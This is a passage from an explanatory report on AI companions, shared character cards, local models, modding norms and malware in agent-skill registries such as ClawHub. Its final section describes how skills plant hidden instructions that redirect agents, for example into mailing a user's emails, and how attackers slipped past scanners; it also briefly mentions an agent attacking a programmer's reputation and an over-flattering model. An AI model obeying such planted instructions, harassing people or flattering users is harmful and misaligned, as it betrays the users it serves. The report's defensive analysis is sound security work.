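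The evidence on dependence therefore comes from hosted companions, and it is mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which companions reduced loneliness under some conditions, and a longer experiment in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence.

Local use might make dependence either more or less likely. It might be less likely because no company is tuning the character to keep the user talking. The UK survey's researchers also tested 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found more relationship-seeking behavior in the newer ones, so someone who keeps an old model avoids that trend. But a local character has no message limit and costs almost nothing to run all night. Its user can also delete any reply that disagrees with them, which over time might produce a companion that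 never challenges them.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found that the steep learning curve was one of the main deterrents to running models locally. The study covered 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. This difficulty probably stops most young children and many people in acute distress, but a teenager who already modifies games could set up the software in an afternoon.

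### Fraud, impersonation and harassment

SentinelLABS notes that criminals already use hosted models for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Providers respond with fraud teams, usage limits and bans. A criminal who runs a model locally avoids all of these and may also save money. One member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. That saving matters to someone who sends millions of messages, but a swindler who courts a few lonely people would hardly notice it, since the provider charges only five cents per million tokens. The swindler benefits from a local model because no provider can close the account partway through the scam.

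Hobbyists who carelessly leave their machines exposed can also become victims themselves. An attacker who finds such a machine can use it while the owner pays for the electricity, and messages the attacker sends through the owner's home connection look to other websites as if they came from an ordinary household. SentinelLABS considers machines where the model can use tools the most serious risk, because a stranger could get the model to reveal files or run commands.

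The character definition adds less to the risk of fraud than the model does. A card can keep a false identity consistent across hundreds of conversations, but criminals could already do that with a script. A card can also imitate a real person. If Joel had kept the botany teacher's name in the soul file, his agent could have signed emails as her, though a cloned voice or a fake photograph would probably fool more people than a few favourite sayings. The evidence of fraud with such characters is indirect. It consists of visible prompts that might enable fraud and 10a Labs' broad count of malicious applications people have built, which does not record who was cheated.

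In harassment cases, too, the local character often matters least. ABA Journal's *Man who generated sexually explicit deepfakes may be first convicted* reports that James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and other charges after harassing women with AI-generated sexual images. The harm came from the images. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a programmer's reputation, ran on hosted models with their safeguards in place. Neither case required a local agent, but local agents do add risk, because a stalker could use one to keep up a campaign for months without a provider noticing.

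Fraud and harassment are easier to detect than dependence or private role-play because they have to reach a victim. Even when the model runs at home, the message or payment goes through an email service, social network or bank, which keeps records and can block accounts. The victim may also have a copy of the message. Someone who only talks to a character on their own computer leaves no such records.

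### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

A provider that hosts a companion can step in, but it can also take the companion away. The most closely studied case is Replika, a companion app that roughly half its users treated as a romantic partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without warning, so companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

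De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Some of this increase reflects a busier forum, but the proportion of negative posts also rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. The same period in 2022 showed no such change. Users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and the forum's moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

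A separate survey by the same team helps explain the reaction. The team asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn the loss of various things. They rated their companion at 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite car, app or game character. The team recruited them through Replika's official forums, so they were probably more attached to their companions than the average user.

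A study by Do and colleagues looked for a general pattern across 30 changes at 19 companion platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The changes included total shutdowns, OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and Character.AI's ban on minors. In 20 cases the company gave users no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

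For 19 of the changes, the researchers had enough data to measure the reaction on Reddit, using 7.1 million posts and comments. Software flagged those that expressed anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and so on. For each day *t*, counted from the date of the change, the model of how common such posts were was, in simplified form,

level = *α* + *βt* + controls + *D*(*θ* + *ψt*)

where *α* is the usual level, *β* the existing trend, and *D* is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The controls come from three unrelated forums, including one on films, and allow for whatever else was affecting Reddit at the time. That leaves *θ* as the sudden jump when the change took effect and *ψ* as the speed at which it grew or faded. For suicidal expression *θ* was 0.109 on a logarithmic scale, which means that the odds of such a post rose by 11.5%. If 2% of a forum's posts had contained suicidal expression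 before, about 2.2% would afterwards.

The table gives the jump for an average change and how much larger it was in two kinds of cases. Dashes mark effects that did not pass the researchers' statistical test.

| Expression in posts | Average change | Extra if users lost something the relationship relied on | Extra if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
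| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |

The estimates are imprecise, with the average change in suicidal expression likely to lie between a fall of about 1% and a rise of 25%. Except where users lost access altogether, the study included only changes that had visibly upset people, so the averages don't describe ordinary updates. The software judged posts by their wording, so it may have wrongly classed people as suicidal for writing that a company killed their companion. The measurements come from forum posts, not patients, and stop after two weeks, when stress was already easing. Still, together with the Replika study, they are fairly good evidence that abrupt changes hurt some users.

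### Weighing a provider's help against privacy and continuity

A person who has the model and the character card on their own disk is protected from all 30 kinds of surprise. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many called the shutdown a death and tried to recreate their companion elsewhere. When the makers of Moxie, a robot companion for children, lost their funding, they gave families some of the protection of local use by releasing OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers.

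Running a character locally also removes a more constant worry, that the company has secretly updated it. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, about 22% of the discussions of models mentioned a companion's personality drifting even though the version hadn't changed. Users of hosted companions can't tell whether the company has adjusted something or they are imagining it. A long chat, a changed setting or a self-edited soul file can still alter a local character, though. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that people feel an update as a loss when it disrupts several of the traits by which they recognise the companion. If so, saving the character card alone may not prevent that loss, since the model supplies many of those traits.

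Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA had similar reasons for running their own models. Members valued systems that don't change without notice, freedom from filters that block horror stories and erotic role-play, and control over their data. One used a model in therapy work and needed it to run locally to protect patients' privacy. But local software protects privacy only if its owner sets it up properly. UpGuard could read strangers' sexual fantasies because the text was on machines with no security staff.

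Keeping a companion unchanged can also preserve its faults. OpenAI could reverse the update that made GPT-4o too flattering, but nobody can do that for a local user whose model has the same problem, and the user may be the last to notice it. Fifteen of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues studied were made for safety or legal reasons. Their study measured the distress that followed the changes but not the harm the changes prevented, so it can't show whether users were worse off overall.

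The gains and losses also tend to affect different people. Privacy and a stable companion matter most to adults who use a character regularly and are doing reasonably well. Losing a provider's help mainly affects minors and people in crisis, who can include those same adults at other times. There isn't enough evidence to say which effect is larger. A ban on local characters would take away the benefits without much reducing sexual role-play or fraud, since both are already available elsewhere. The stronger reason for concern is that someone in danger may be alone with the character, without a provider to help.

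Some of the help that providers offer could work locally. A front end could display a helpline number when certain words come up, without sending any data, and users who wanted this could leave it on. Reddit's volunteer moderators posted the hotlines in 2023, and moderators of forums for people who run their own characters could do the same. Age checks and bans can't work locally, because the user can remove them. A fourteen-year-old's protection then depends on parents, who may not know that the software is there.

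## What game modding and open-source deepfake software show about community norms

When Tomas deleted Ana's line about doctors and posted his own version of Wren, nobody stopped him. On Nexus Mods, one of the largest sites for game mods (user-made changes to video games), he would have needed Ana's permission. The long record of modding shows which customs last when some members want to break them. Open-source deepfake software has a shorter record, but it provides more evidence about harm to outsiders such as the botany teacher.

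### How modding communities keep order

Nexus Mods hosts more than 600,000 mods for over 3,000 games, according to *Democratizing Game Modding with GenAI* (Zand Miralvand, Ronagh Nikghalb and colleagues, 2025). The paper's review of earlier research found that people make mods mainly to express themselves, enjoy a game more, find work in the industry and belong to a group. The last two depend on other people's good opinion, which a community can withhold.

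The same review describes an open-source attitude among modders, in which anyone may edit and reuse a mod. Nexus Mods' *File Submission Guidelines* are stricter. Anyone who reuses another modder's work must credit the author and get permission, asking for it if the author hasn't stated any terms. Authors can set conditions, which staff try to enforce "within reason". An author can't withdraw permission once the other modder has published, unless that modder breaks the conditions. Under these rules, Ana could have let anyone adapt Wren as long as they kept the line about doctors.

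Nexus Mods depends on its members to report violations because, according to its *Moderation Policy*, people upload too much for staff to check in advance. Employees and volunteer moderators mostly act on these reports, and they can hide a file while they investigate it. They post formal warnings and bans on a public forum, with the reasons. Each person may have only one account, which makes it harder for a banned modder to return under another name. However, members are not allowed to complain publicly about moderators' decisions, so the published record mainly gives the staff's side.

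Game companies have more say on the Steam Workshop, where players share mods through Valve's PC game store. *Steam Workshop*, a Steamworks guide for game developers, describes two versions. In a ready-to-use Workshop, anyone can publish a mod and players can install it at once. In a curated one, players vote on submissions and the developer decides which to add to the game. Developers can let chosen moderators mark any Workshop file as banned, according to Steamworks. Facepunch, the company behind the sandbox game *Garry's Mod*, adds its own rules to Steam's.

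Steam removes items that break its rules, and people who keep breaking them can lose access to all its community features. Users can't upload from a borrowed copy of a game or during a free trial weekend, so someone who starts again with a new account may have to buy the game again. For three of its own games, Valve also began requiring approval before new items appeared. PC Gamer's *Steam Workshop items for CS:GO, Dota 2, and TF2* reports that scammers had been promising "free skins" (decorations for weapons and characters) to anyone who subscribed to their items. Modders who already had many subscribers didn't have to wait for approval.

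Publishers and governments also put pressure on modders. The licence for the program modders use to edit *Skyrim*, reproduced in UESP's *Skyrim Mod:EULA*, forbids any use it doesn't expressly allow. British and EU law led Nexus Mods to change its rules on adult content, according to GamesRadar+'s *Weeks after changing owners, Nexus Mods updates rules*. The site's former owner said the alternative was to be "fined out of existence".

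These are written rules, and they don't show how often anyone enforces them. Cases in which something went wrong are more informative.

### Four failures and who responded

#### Hot Coffee

*Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* went on sale with a rating for players aged 17 and over. In 2005 a mod called Hot Coffee switched on a sexually explicit mini-game. The publisher, Take-Two, at first blamed outside modders, according to GameSpot's *FTC Hot Coffee ruling scalds, but doesn't burn Take-Two*. But the developers had left the scenes on the original discs and only disabled the code.

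Most shops refused to sell the game after its rating changed to adults only. The companies released an edition without the scenes in September 2005. The US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2006), then charged them with failing to tell buyers what the discs contained. The case ended without a fine, but the FTC's proposed settlement required the companies to disclose content more clearly on packaging.

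Modders exposed this failure, but the company had caused it, and institutions that could put pressure on the company responded. An open-weight chat model is much like the first disc, because its trained refusals hide abilities that are still in the file. In both cases, testing the product as sold misses what a user can switch on. The second edition is more like a model whose developer filtered the training data.

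#### Fractureiser

In June 2023, *Minecraft* players discovered malware, later named Fractureiser, in mods and server add-ons on CurseForge and BukkitDev. Once it ran, it copied itself into other mod files on the same computer. It also stole login details and replaced cryptocurrency addresses the victim had copied to the clipboard, so that payments went to the attacker. The attacker had got into the account of a well-known modpack team, so some infected files carried a name players trusted.

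Volunteers from several modding projects, including some competing ones, worked together in a chat channel to analyze the malware. They published an explanation, instructions for cleaning an infected computer and tools for finding the files. CurseForge removed the infected files and released its own detection tool. The volunteers had skills that most players lack, and they had strong reason to hurry because their own computers and reputations were at risk.

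#### NullBulge

SentinelOne's *NullBulge* describes a criminal group that appeared between April and June 2024 and targeted gamers and AI hobbyists. The group spread infected mods for BeamNG, a driving simulator, through forums and mod sites. When the game loaded one of these mods, it ran a script that downloaded a program giving the attackers remote control of the computer. The attackers then used this control to install ransomware.

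On Hugging Face, the group offered a "SillyTavern Character Generator" that installed fake versions of ordinary programming libraries. These collected the passwords saved in the victim's browsers and sent them out through Discord, a chat service. Someone who only wanted help writing a card could have lost their email and bank logins. The generator could do this because it was a program, while a card by itself is only text. However, people who give characters skills are also installing code.

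Players again warned others about the attack in a thread titled "BeamNG mods are not safe anymore", posted on the game's forum on 4 June. Eric Parker explained the attack in more detail in a YouTube video.

NullBulge claimed to be protecting artists from AI. It also sold stolen passwords and OpenAI API keys. A security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Understanding NullBulge, the New AI-Fighting 'Hacktivist' Group* thought money was a more likely motive for the group's later theft of data from Disney. Some people who chat with AI characters use other people's API keys, but it isn't known whether any of NullBulge's keys reached them.

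#### Mods that moved after a ban

In August 2022, Nexus Mods removed a mod for *Marvel's Spider-Man Remastered* that replaced the Pride flags in the game's New York with American flags. The uploader had posted it from a second account, and the site banned both accounts. ModDB, another large site, also took the mod down. A year later, Nexus Mods took down a mod that removed the pronoun choice from the space game *Starfield*. Copies of such mods went up on smaller sites with looser rules.

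Nexus Mods now explicitly bans files that remove pronouns when the purpose is clearly to divide people. It has also banned mods about American social and political issues since September 2020. The bans let the site choose what it was associated with, but they couldn't settle an argument in which each side thought the other was behaving badly. Copies of the banned mods also remained usable, because someone who owns the game can install a mod from anywhere. Download counts for the same mods before and after they moved to other sites would show how much the bans reduced their audience.

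### A deepfake project that refused to help

Almost nobody in a modding community defends malware. Deepfake software replaces one person's face in a video with another's. It is a harder test of community norms because its users want what it does and the people it harms are usually outside the community. A 2019 count found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

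For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people who worked on or used an open-source program for making deepfakes. The researchers chose the project because it had taken a public stand on ethics. Its leaders stated that the software was not for changing faces without consent or for hiding that a video was fake, and they refused to support illegal, unethical or pornographic uses.

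The deepfake project's leaders enforced their rules mainly by withholding advice. The software was hard to use well, and more than 500 people were often online at once on the project's chat server and message board, asking for and giving help. Anyone who even discussed pornography there faced an immediate ban. One leader summed up the policy as "we refuse to support you". The policy also covered consensual pornography, partly because moderators had no practical way to check who had consented.

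The leaders also considered building safeguards into the program, such as a filter to block pornography or a watermark to mark videos as fake. They decided against it because anyone who could read the code could remove the safeguards, and because someone annoyed by the filter would fork the project, meaning copy it and continue without the filter. Users might then follow the copy to a community with no ethical rules, and the leaders would lose the influence they had.

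The licence made both of these possible. The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets people use the software for any purpose (open-source programmers call this Freedom 0) and requires anyone who publishes a changed version to give others the same freedom. Participants told the researchers that they couldn't add restrictions now, and this was largely true because every past contributor, many of them anonymous, would have to agree. But Widder and colleagues point out that a leader who regretted the lack of control had helped choose the licence.

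One participant disagreed that safeguards were pointless. He thought that people who wanted pornography mostly cared about the result, not how the program worked, so a built-in restriction would stop many of them, though not the good programmers. Supporters of control over distribution also argue that inconvenience deters many people, but the leaders never tested whether it does.

There is also no measure of how much abuse the refusals prevented. Widder and colleagues write that the norms had clear effects, but their evidence is mostly participants' beliefs. A leader conceded that people who misused the software are "not going to tell us". One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports. He used the reports to improve the software and tried not to read what people were making, because it didn't matter for that work. Members also disagreed about the central case, even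 though the project was chosen for its ethics. Another participant thought it acceptable to make pornography of someone without their consent as long as nobody else saw it.

The leaders had also faced outside pressure. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and Discord had banned some members, all because of the software's association with pornography. One leader said the public statement was a response to the search removal and the blocking. A rival project linked directly to a pornographic site for its technical support and, according to the leaders, had not faced the same restrictions. Many members sincerely believed in the ethical rules, but the rules also helped keep the project online.

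### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A developer who doesn't accept Freedom 0 can choose a licence that bans particular uses. The best-known family is RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses), which includes the type BigCode used for its coding model. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences of this kind, including the one for Meta's Llama 2. Almost all the licences had terms on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

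Such terms were rare at first and then spread. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that 0.54% of the models on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL licence in late September 2022. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025, 19% of models with licence information had a licence written for machine learning, a broader category that often includes limits on use.

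They found that the limits rarely reach the final application. Only 0.4% of applications using a model with one of these machine-learning licences had the same kind of licence. The figure was 6.7% for non-commercial licences, 25.3% for copyleft licences, which like the GPL require changed versions to stay under the same terms, and 91.9% for permissive licences, which require little more than credit. Overall, 35.5% of the links between a model and an application broke the model's terms by the researchers' rules. In most of those cases, the model had a machine-learning licence and the application had a permissive one.

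The 35.5% depends heavily on those rules. When the researchers checked the same links with the European Union's tool for comparing licences, which ignores limits on how people use a model, the figure was 3.2%. Some applications also download the model from Hugging Face only when they start, and a court might not count that as passing the model on. The result for safety is much the same, because a person who reads only the application's licence won't see that the model's developer banned any uses.

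These licence conflicts probably come more from carelessness than defiance. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that application authors could fix 86.4% of them by choosing another licence.

Licence terms also loosen as people make new models from old ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared 320,065 pairs in which one model on Hugging Face came from another, and found that the licence changed in about 15% of them, mostly from a restrictive licence to a looser one. If that rate held in every generation, about 61% of models would still have the original licence after three generations.

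Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, the licence for earlier versions of its Gemma family of open-weight models, required anyone who shared a changed version to pass on the agreement. It banned sexually explicit uses, giving "sexual chatbots" as an example, and let people add their own terms only if these didn't conflict with Google's. Yet people who replaced the licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two permissive licences that don't ban sexually explicit uses. Makers of role-play models had an obvious reason to prefer these licences, but the study didn't examine why anyone switched.

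Google has since dropped the ban from its own licence. In *Gemma 4* (2026), it announced that its newest models would use the Apache 2.0 licence so that developers could build without having to deal with "prescriptive terms of service". A hobbyist can therefore turn Gemma 4 into a sexual companion without breaching its licence. In the same announcement, Google counted more than 100,000 variants of earlier Gemma models.

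Even credit gets lost, although every permissive licence requires it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that just 3.2% of models with a permissive label included both the full licence and a copyright notice. Only 5.75% of the applications built on that 3.2% kept the notice. Among the applications on GitHub, 74.2% included both documents. Programmers can keep licence files in order, and they do so much more often on GitHub, where this has long been normal practice.

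A use restriction in a licence can still give a hub a reason to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face staff cited a project's licence when they removed a model related to China's leader, Xi Jinping. It is unclear who asked for the removal. Somebody has to notice the model and complain, though, and the botany teacher is much less likely to do that than the representatives of a head of state.

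### AI characters inside games

Modding overlaps with character sharing when people use language models to create or run game characters. Zand Miralvand and colleagues built StarCharM, a tool for *Stardew Valley*, a farming game in which players befriend the villagers. The player describes a new villager, chooses from the tool's suggestions and adjusts the details, and StarCharM then produces a mod. A villager in this game consists of files that set out personality traits, dialogue, favourite gifts and a daily schedule, much like a character card with a schedule added.

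Most villagers that people have added by hand are harmless. The researchers looked at 30 of the most popular character mods for the game and classed 21 as light-hearted, including one that adds a hero from a Japanese cartoon. Three told serious stories about subjects such as alcoholism and depression.

Ten players who tried StarCharM enjoyed seeing their ideas come to life but found that the tool struggled with complicated ones. Some worried that it would weaken the ties between modders. Tools like this could also make it harder for a community to govern itself. The deepfake project's leaders could punish people by refusing to help them, which works only while beginners need help. If an AI tool can answer their questions or write the mod for them, refusing to help is a weaker punishment.

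Other developers run a language model during play. *I Built an AI Companion That Actually Plays With You* (Kalogiros, 2026) describes Varkos, an AI dog for *Skyrim* that fights, fetches objects and follows multi-step spoken instructions. Most of it runs on the player's own computer, because Kalogiros didn't want a private game to become "metered and surveilled". Varkos starts as a proud demon who hates being a dog, and its personality changes slowly as it travels with the player. A larger hosted model makes these changes and can also alter parts of the companion's vocabulary and code. The system keeps earlier versions and can restore them. Saved versions of MJ Rathbun's soul file would have answered Shambaugh's question about it.

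A moderator can read all of a StarCharM villager's lines before players install the mod, because they are in its files, but can't read in advance what a companion like Varkos will say. Nexus Mods forbids mods that make child characters available for romance, and judges age by appearance and manner, so a 200-year-old vampire in a child's body counts as a child. Moderators can enforce this rule on written dialogue, but if a language model generates the dialogue, a player could lead the character into a romance that isn't in any file.

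The same guidelines generally ban files that connect to the internet unless the mod can't work without a connection. Developers of mods that need one must explain the reason to staff and give them the source code. A companion that runs entirely on the player's computer would not fall under this rule, so it would get less scrutiny than one that uses a hosted model.

The game also limits what a character can do. In one demonstration, Varkos brought the player the wrong sword. Wren made a comparable mistake with access to Joel's email and sent his aunt advice about a month-long cough. Hobbyists who want an agent with a personality can get much of what they enjoy inside a game, where most mistakes affect only the player. But this protection depends on the software around the model. Varkos keeps the microphone on throughout a session, and *Skyrim* would not stop another developer from connecting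 a companion to the player's email.

### Which norms could work for character cards

Modders' customs have practical supports, and people who share cards and run models at home lack most of them.

| What supports the custom in modding | The position for cards and local models |
|---|---|
| A mod needs a particular game, and its publisher can set terms or change the game | A card works with many front ends and models, and no single company controls them |
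| Most players look for mods on a few large sites | Hubs attract many users, but people can also send a card in a chat message |
| A banned uploader loses a public record and sometimes access to a paid game | An anonymous author can start again under a new name |
| Moderators can compare a mod with the original game | A new character has no original to compare it with |
| A bad mod mainly harms people who install it, and they complain | A character can harm people who have never heard of the hub |

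One qualification to the first row is that publishers have little control over single-player mods already on people's computers, such as copies of the banned *Spider-Man* mod. They influence modding mostly through the sites that host mods and through game updates. Card hubs could put similar pressure on card authors, but the hubs have no equivalent of a game publisher with a brand to protect.

Nexus Mods tells authors to use the unmodified game as the standard for how children may dress and behave, so moderators don't have to invent one. For Wren, the nearest thing to an original is Ana's first version. If a hub kept that version and showed what later authors had changed, moderators and users could compare later versions with it.

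Card users will probably warn each other about malware, as players and volunteers did in both malware cases, because they too could be the next victims. They may be slower to analyse an attack, since people can write good characters without knowing how to read code, whereas many *Minecraft* modders are programmers. Trusting well-known creators isn't enough protection, since their accounts can be hijacked, as the modpack account was.

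People can credit earlier work and note their changes in a minute, without a publisher. But the licence studies suggest that good intentions won't be enough. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that a model's page was on average about half as long as the page for the model it came from, so explanations get shorter with each remix. The difference between GitHub and Hugging Face suggests that people keep better records on sites where this is expected.

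Refusing to help is a weaker sanction for cards than for deepfakes, because the deepfake program took skill and patience to use, while Ruth needed only a few sentences to turn Wren into her teacher. Refusing to help might still work for harder tasks, such as fine-tuning a model to imitate a particular person, as long as experienced hobbyists agree on what they won't teach.

Permissions and bans are mostly ineffective without a central site. Ana could write any conditions she liked into her card, but once people pass it around privately, no staff can enforce them. Bans also depend on the community objecting to the behaviour, but Chub AI's members made thousands of characters that most outsiders would want removed.

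These norms protect outsiders the least. Steam forbids people to upload pictures of others without permission, and Nexus Mods bans the use of files to harass anyone, but both sites rely on reports, and people can't report a file they don't know exists. In the deepfake project, companies with no stake in the software applied pressure that the victims couldn't. A card community would probably need similar pressure from its hosts, search engines or payment firms before it put outsiders' interests ahead of its members' wishes.

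A hub could start by asking on its upload form which card a new version is based on and what its author removed. Tomas would probably have answered honestly because he had no reason to hide his change. Ruth could also have answered honestly that she had removed the sentence about all ages, but the form would not have recorded anything about her teacher.

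## Whether scanning, signing and permissions protect users of shared agents

An upload form that asks what changed works for honest people like Tomas, but people who publish malware will lie on it. When Joel gave Wren a skill for ordering garden supplies, he put a stranger's file on a machine that could send email in his name, and he had no easy way to tell whether the file was safe. Scanners, signatures and permissions are supposed to help with this. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, is the best place to check whether they do, because attackers flooded it with malicious skills in early 2026 and several security companies counted the ones they found.

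### How written instructions can do harm

A skill's description is in the prompt from the start, but its full instructions are added only when a request seems to need them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, point out that a harmful line in a description can therefore affect an agent that never uses the skill. If the instructions include a script, the runtime executes it and shows the model only the result, so the model can't judge what the script did.

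Instructions can do damage without any code. Nothing in the prompt marks which sentences are commands and which are only information. Databases avoid a similar problem by sending commands and values separately, so a customer's name can't run as a command, but skills have no such separation. If Joel's garden skill said that every order requires a copy of his recent emails "for fraud checks", Wren might send them, using the email access he had already given her. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which three lines of text were enough to redirect an agent.

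VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, examined a skill that claimed to fetch financial data (*From Automation to Infection*, 2026). The package contained almost no code, and no engine flagged it. The skill's instructions told users to first download and run another program, which was malware.

### Counting the malicious skills on ClawHub

According to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026, and on 31 January seven attackers published 386. Koi (2026), a security company, disclosed the campaign on 1 February after auditing every skill on the site. Most of the malicious skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube helpers, updaters or connectors for Google's office programs. Their instructions directed users to install a supposedly missing component, which stole passwords, keys and digital wallets.

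Two other counts followed, in Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* and in *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit. The results look contradictory.

| Source | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Every skill on the site at the time |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 of over 10,700 (about 8%) | The same check on a much larger registry |
| Bitdefender, early February | Almost 900 (nearly 20%) | First scans with the company's own checker |
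| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 from 12 accounts | The registry's whole history, including skills already removed |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 of 2,556 (2%) | Skills judged "likely malicious" against a standard list of AI risks |

Much of the difference between the counts comes from when each team looked and what it included, though method also matters. Koi's count of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but the malicious share fell by about a third because the registry almost quadrupled. Antiy's total is the highest because it includes removed skills, so dividing it by the 3,498 skills that were left would be wrong. *ClawdPwned* examined nearly as many skills as Koi's first audit but found a seventh as many malicious ones, perhaps because it used a stricter test or began after the first removals.

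Two accounts published 90% of the 1,184 skills in Antiy's count, so the total shows how quickly a couple of uploaders could work but is weak evidence of how many separate attackers there were. None of these counts measures victims. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them, but a download doesn't show that anyone followed the instructions.

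Attackers could upload skills this quickly because a publisher needed only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, and ClawHub didn't check who was behind the account. The documentation ran to 500 or 700 lines and looked professional, but Antiy thinks AI probably wrote it. Bitdefender saw one account publish a new malicious skill every few minutes. Li and colleagues add that attackers inflated downloads and ratings, and that one malicious skill reached the top of its category, so a cautious user who chose the most popular skill could have picked it.

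### What scanners catch and miss

ClawHub first responded with a report button, which hid any skill that three different users had reported. Within days it also began sending every new skill to VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, an AI model reads the whole package, including its instructions. ClawHub then approves skills rated benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily in case a skill changes. In its announcement, OpenClaw calls the scanning "not a silver bullet" and says that malicious instructions in plain language may get through.

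Attackers adapted almost immediately by keeping the malware outside the skills. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes 40 skills that passed the scan because they contained nothing harmful themselves, but sent users to a convincing fake website for a "required" download. The hosting company took the website offline by 9 February. OpenSourceMalware also found that skills deleted from ClawHub remained in its public GitHub backup, which many people were copying for their own use.

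Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One came with a file so large that many scanners would skip it. Two others contained no conventional malware. One of these had agents pool cryptocurrency in a scheme that benefited its operator. The other gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the products at any time. A companion could do the same very effectively, since its user already trusts it. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

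In June OpenClaw announced that it had added SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. It also published scan results for 67,453 skills. VirusTotal had flagged 7.75% of them, a search for dangerous code patterns 6.57%, and SkillSpector 48.71%. The three methods rarely flagged the same skills. For each pair of methods, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one had flagged.

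A further AI model, ClawScan, uses these findings to classify each skill. It rated 206 skills malicious and 25,504, or 38% of the registry, suspicious. Joel would not have learned much about his skill from such a common warning. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14. These aren't true detection rates, though, because ClawScan's ratings were based partly on both scanners' findings.

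Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, tested scanners on 78 skills they had confirmed as malicious and 22 harmless ones. The table adds up their results across attack types. Two of the methods have no results for nine malicious skills that attack an agent's memory.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
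|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 15 of 78 (19%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| ClawScan | 29 of 78 (37%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| General language model shown a few examples | 52 of 69 (75%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| SkillSieve, a research tool | 56 of 69 (81%) | 1 of 22 (5%) |
| The researchers' own tool | 78 of 78 (100%) | 0 of 22 |

VirusTotal missed all 19 of the skills that attacked through hidden instructions, and ClawScan missed 16. The sample came from the live registry, so it may over-represent skills that ClawHub's scanners had already let through.

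The perfect score in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers built both the tool and the test. The tool also uses a language model as its judge, and the share of skills it called vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% depending on the model. If those runs covered the same 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% must have flagged at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false warnings in a large registry. Suppose 600 of 60,000 skills are malicious. At its rates in this test, ClawScan would catch about 220 of them and also flag about 2,700 harmless skills, so only one warning in 13 would be right. People who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore them. The test included only 22 harmless skills, however, so the real false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher.

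### Attacks since the summer

Scanning hasn't ended the attacks, which have also spread to other registries. In July 2026 a malicious skill on skills.sh, another large registry, reached more than 1.7 million installs. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers had cloned existing skills and added the harmful code later. Li and colleagues report that the hosting sites removed the files within twelve hours of a warning, but copies remained in other collections and on users' machines. The registry cannot recall those copies, just as Ana cannot recall Wren's card.

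In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported on a count by the security company Acronis in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. Later that month, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) described fake versions of popular coding skills. The attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still contained the files. One of the malicious skills was still listed on skills.sh, with three security audits marked "PASS".

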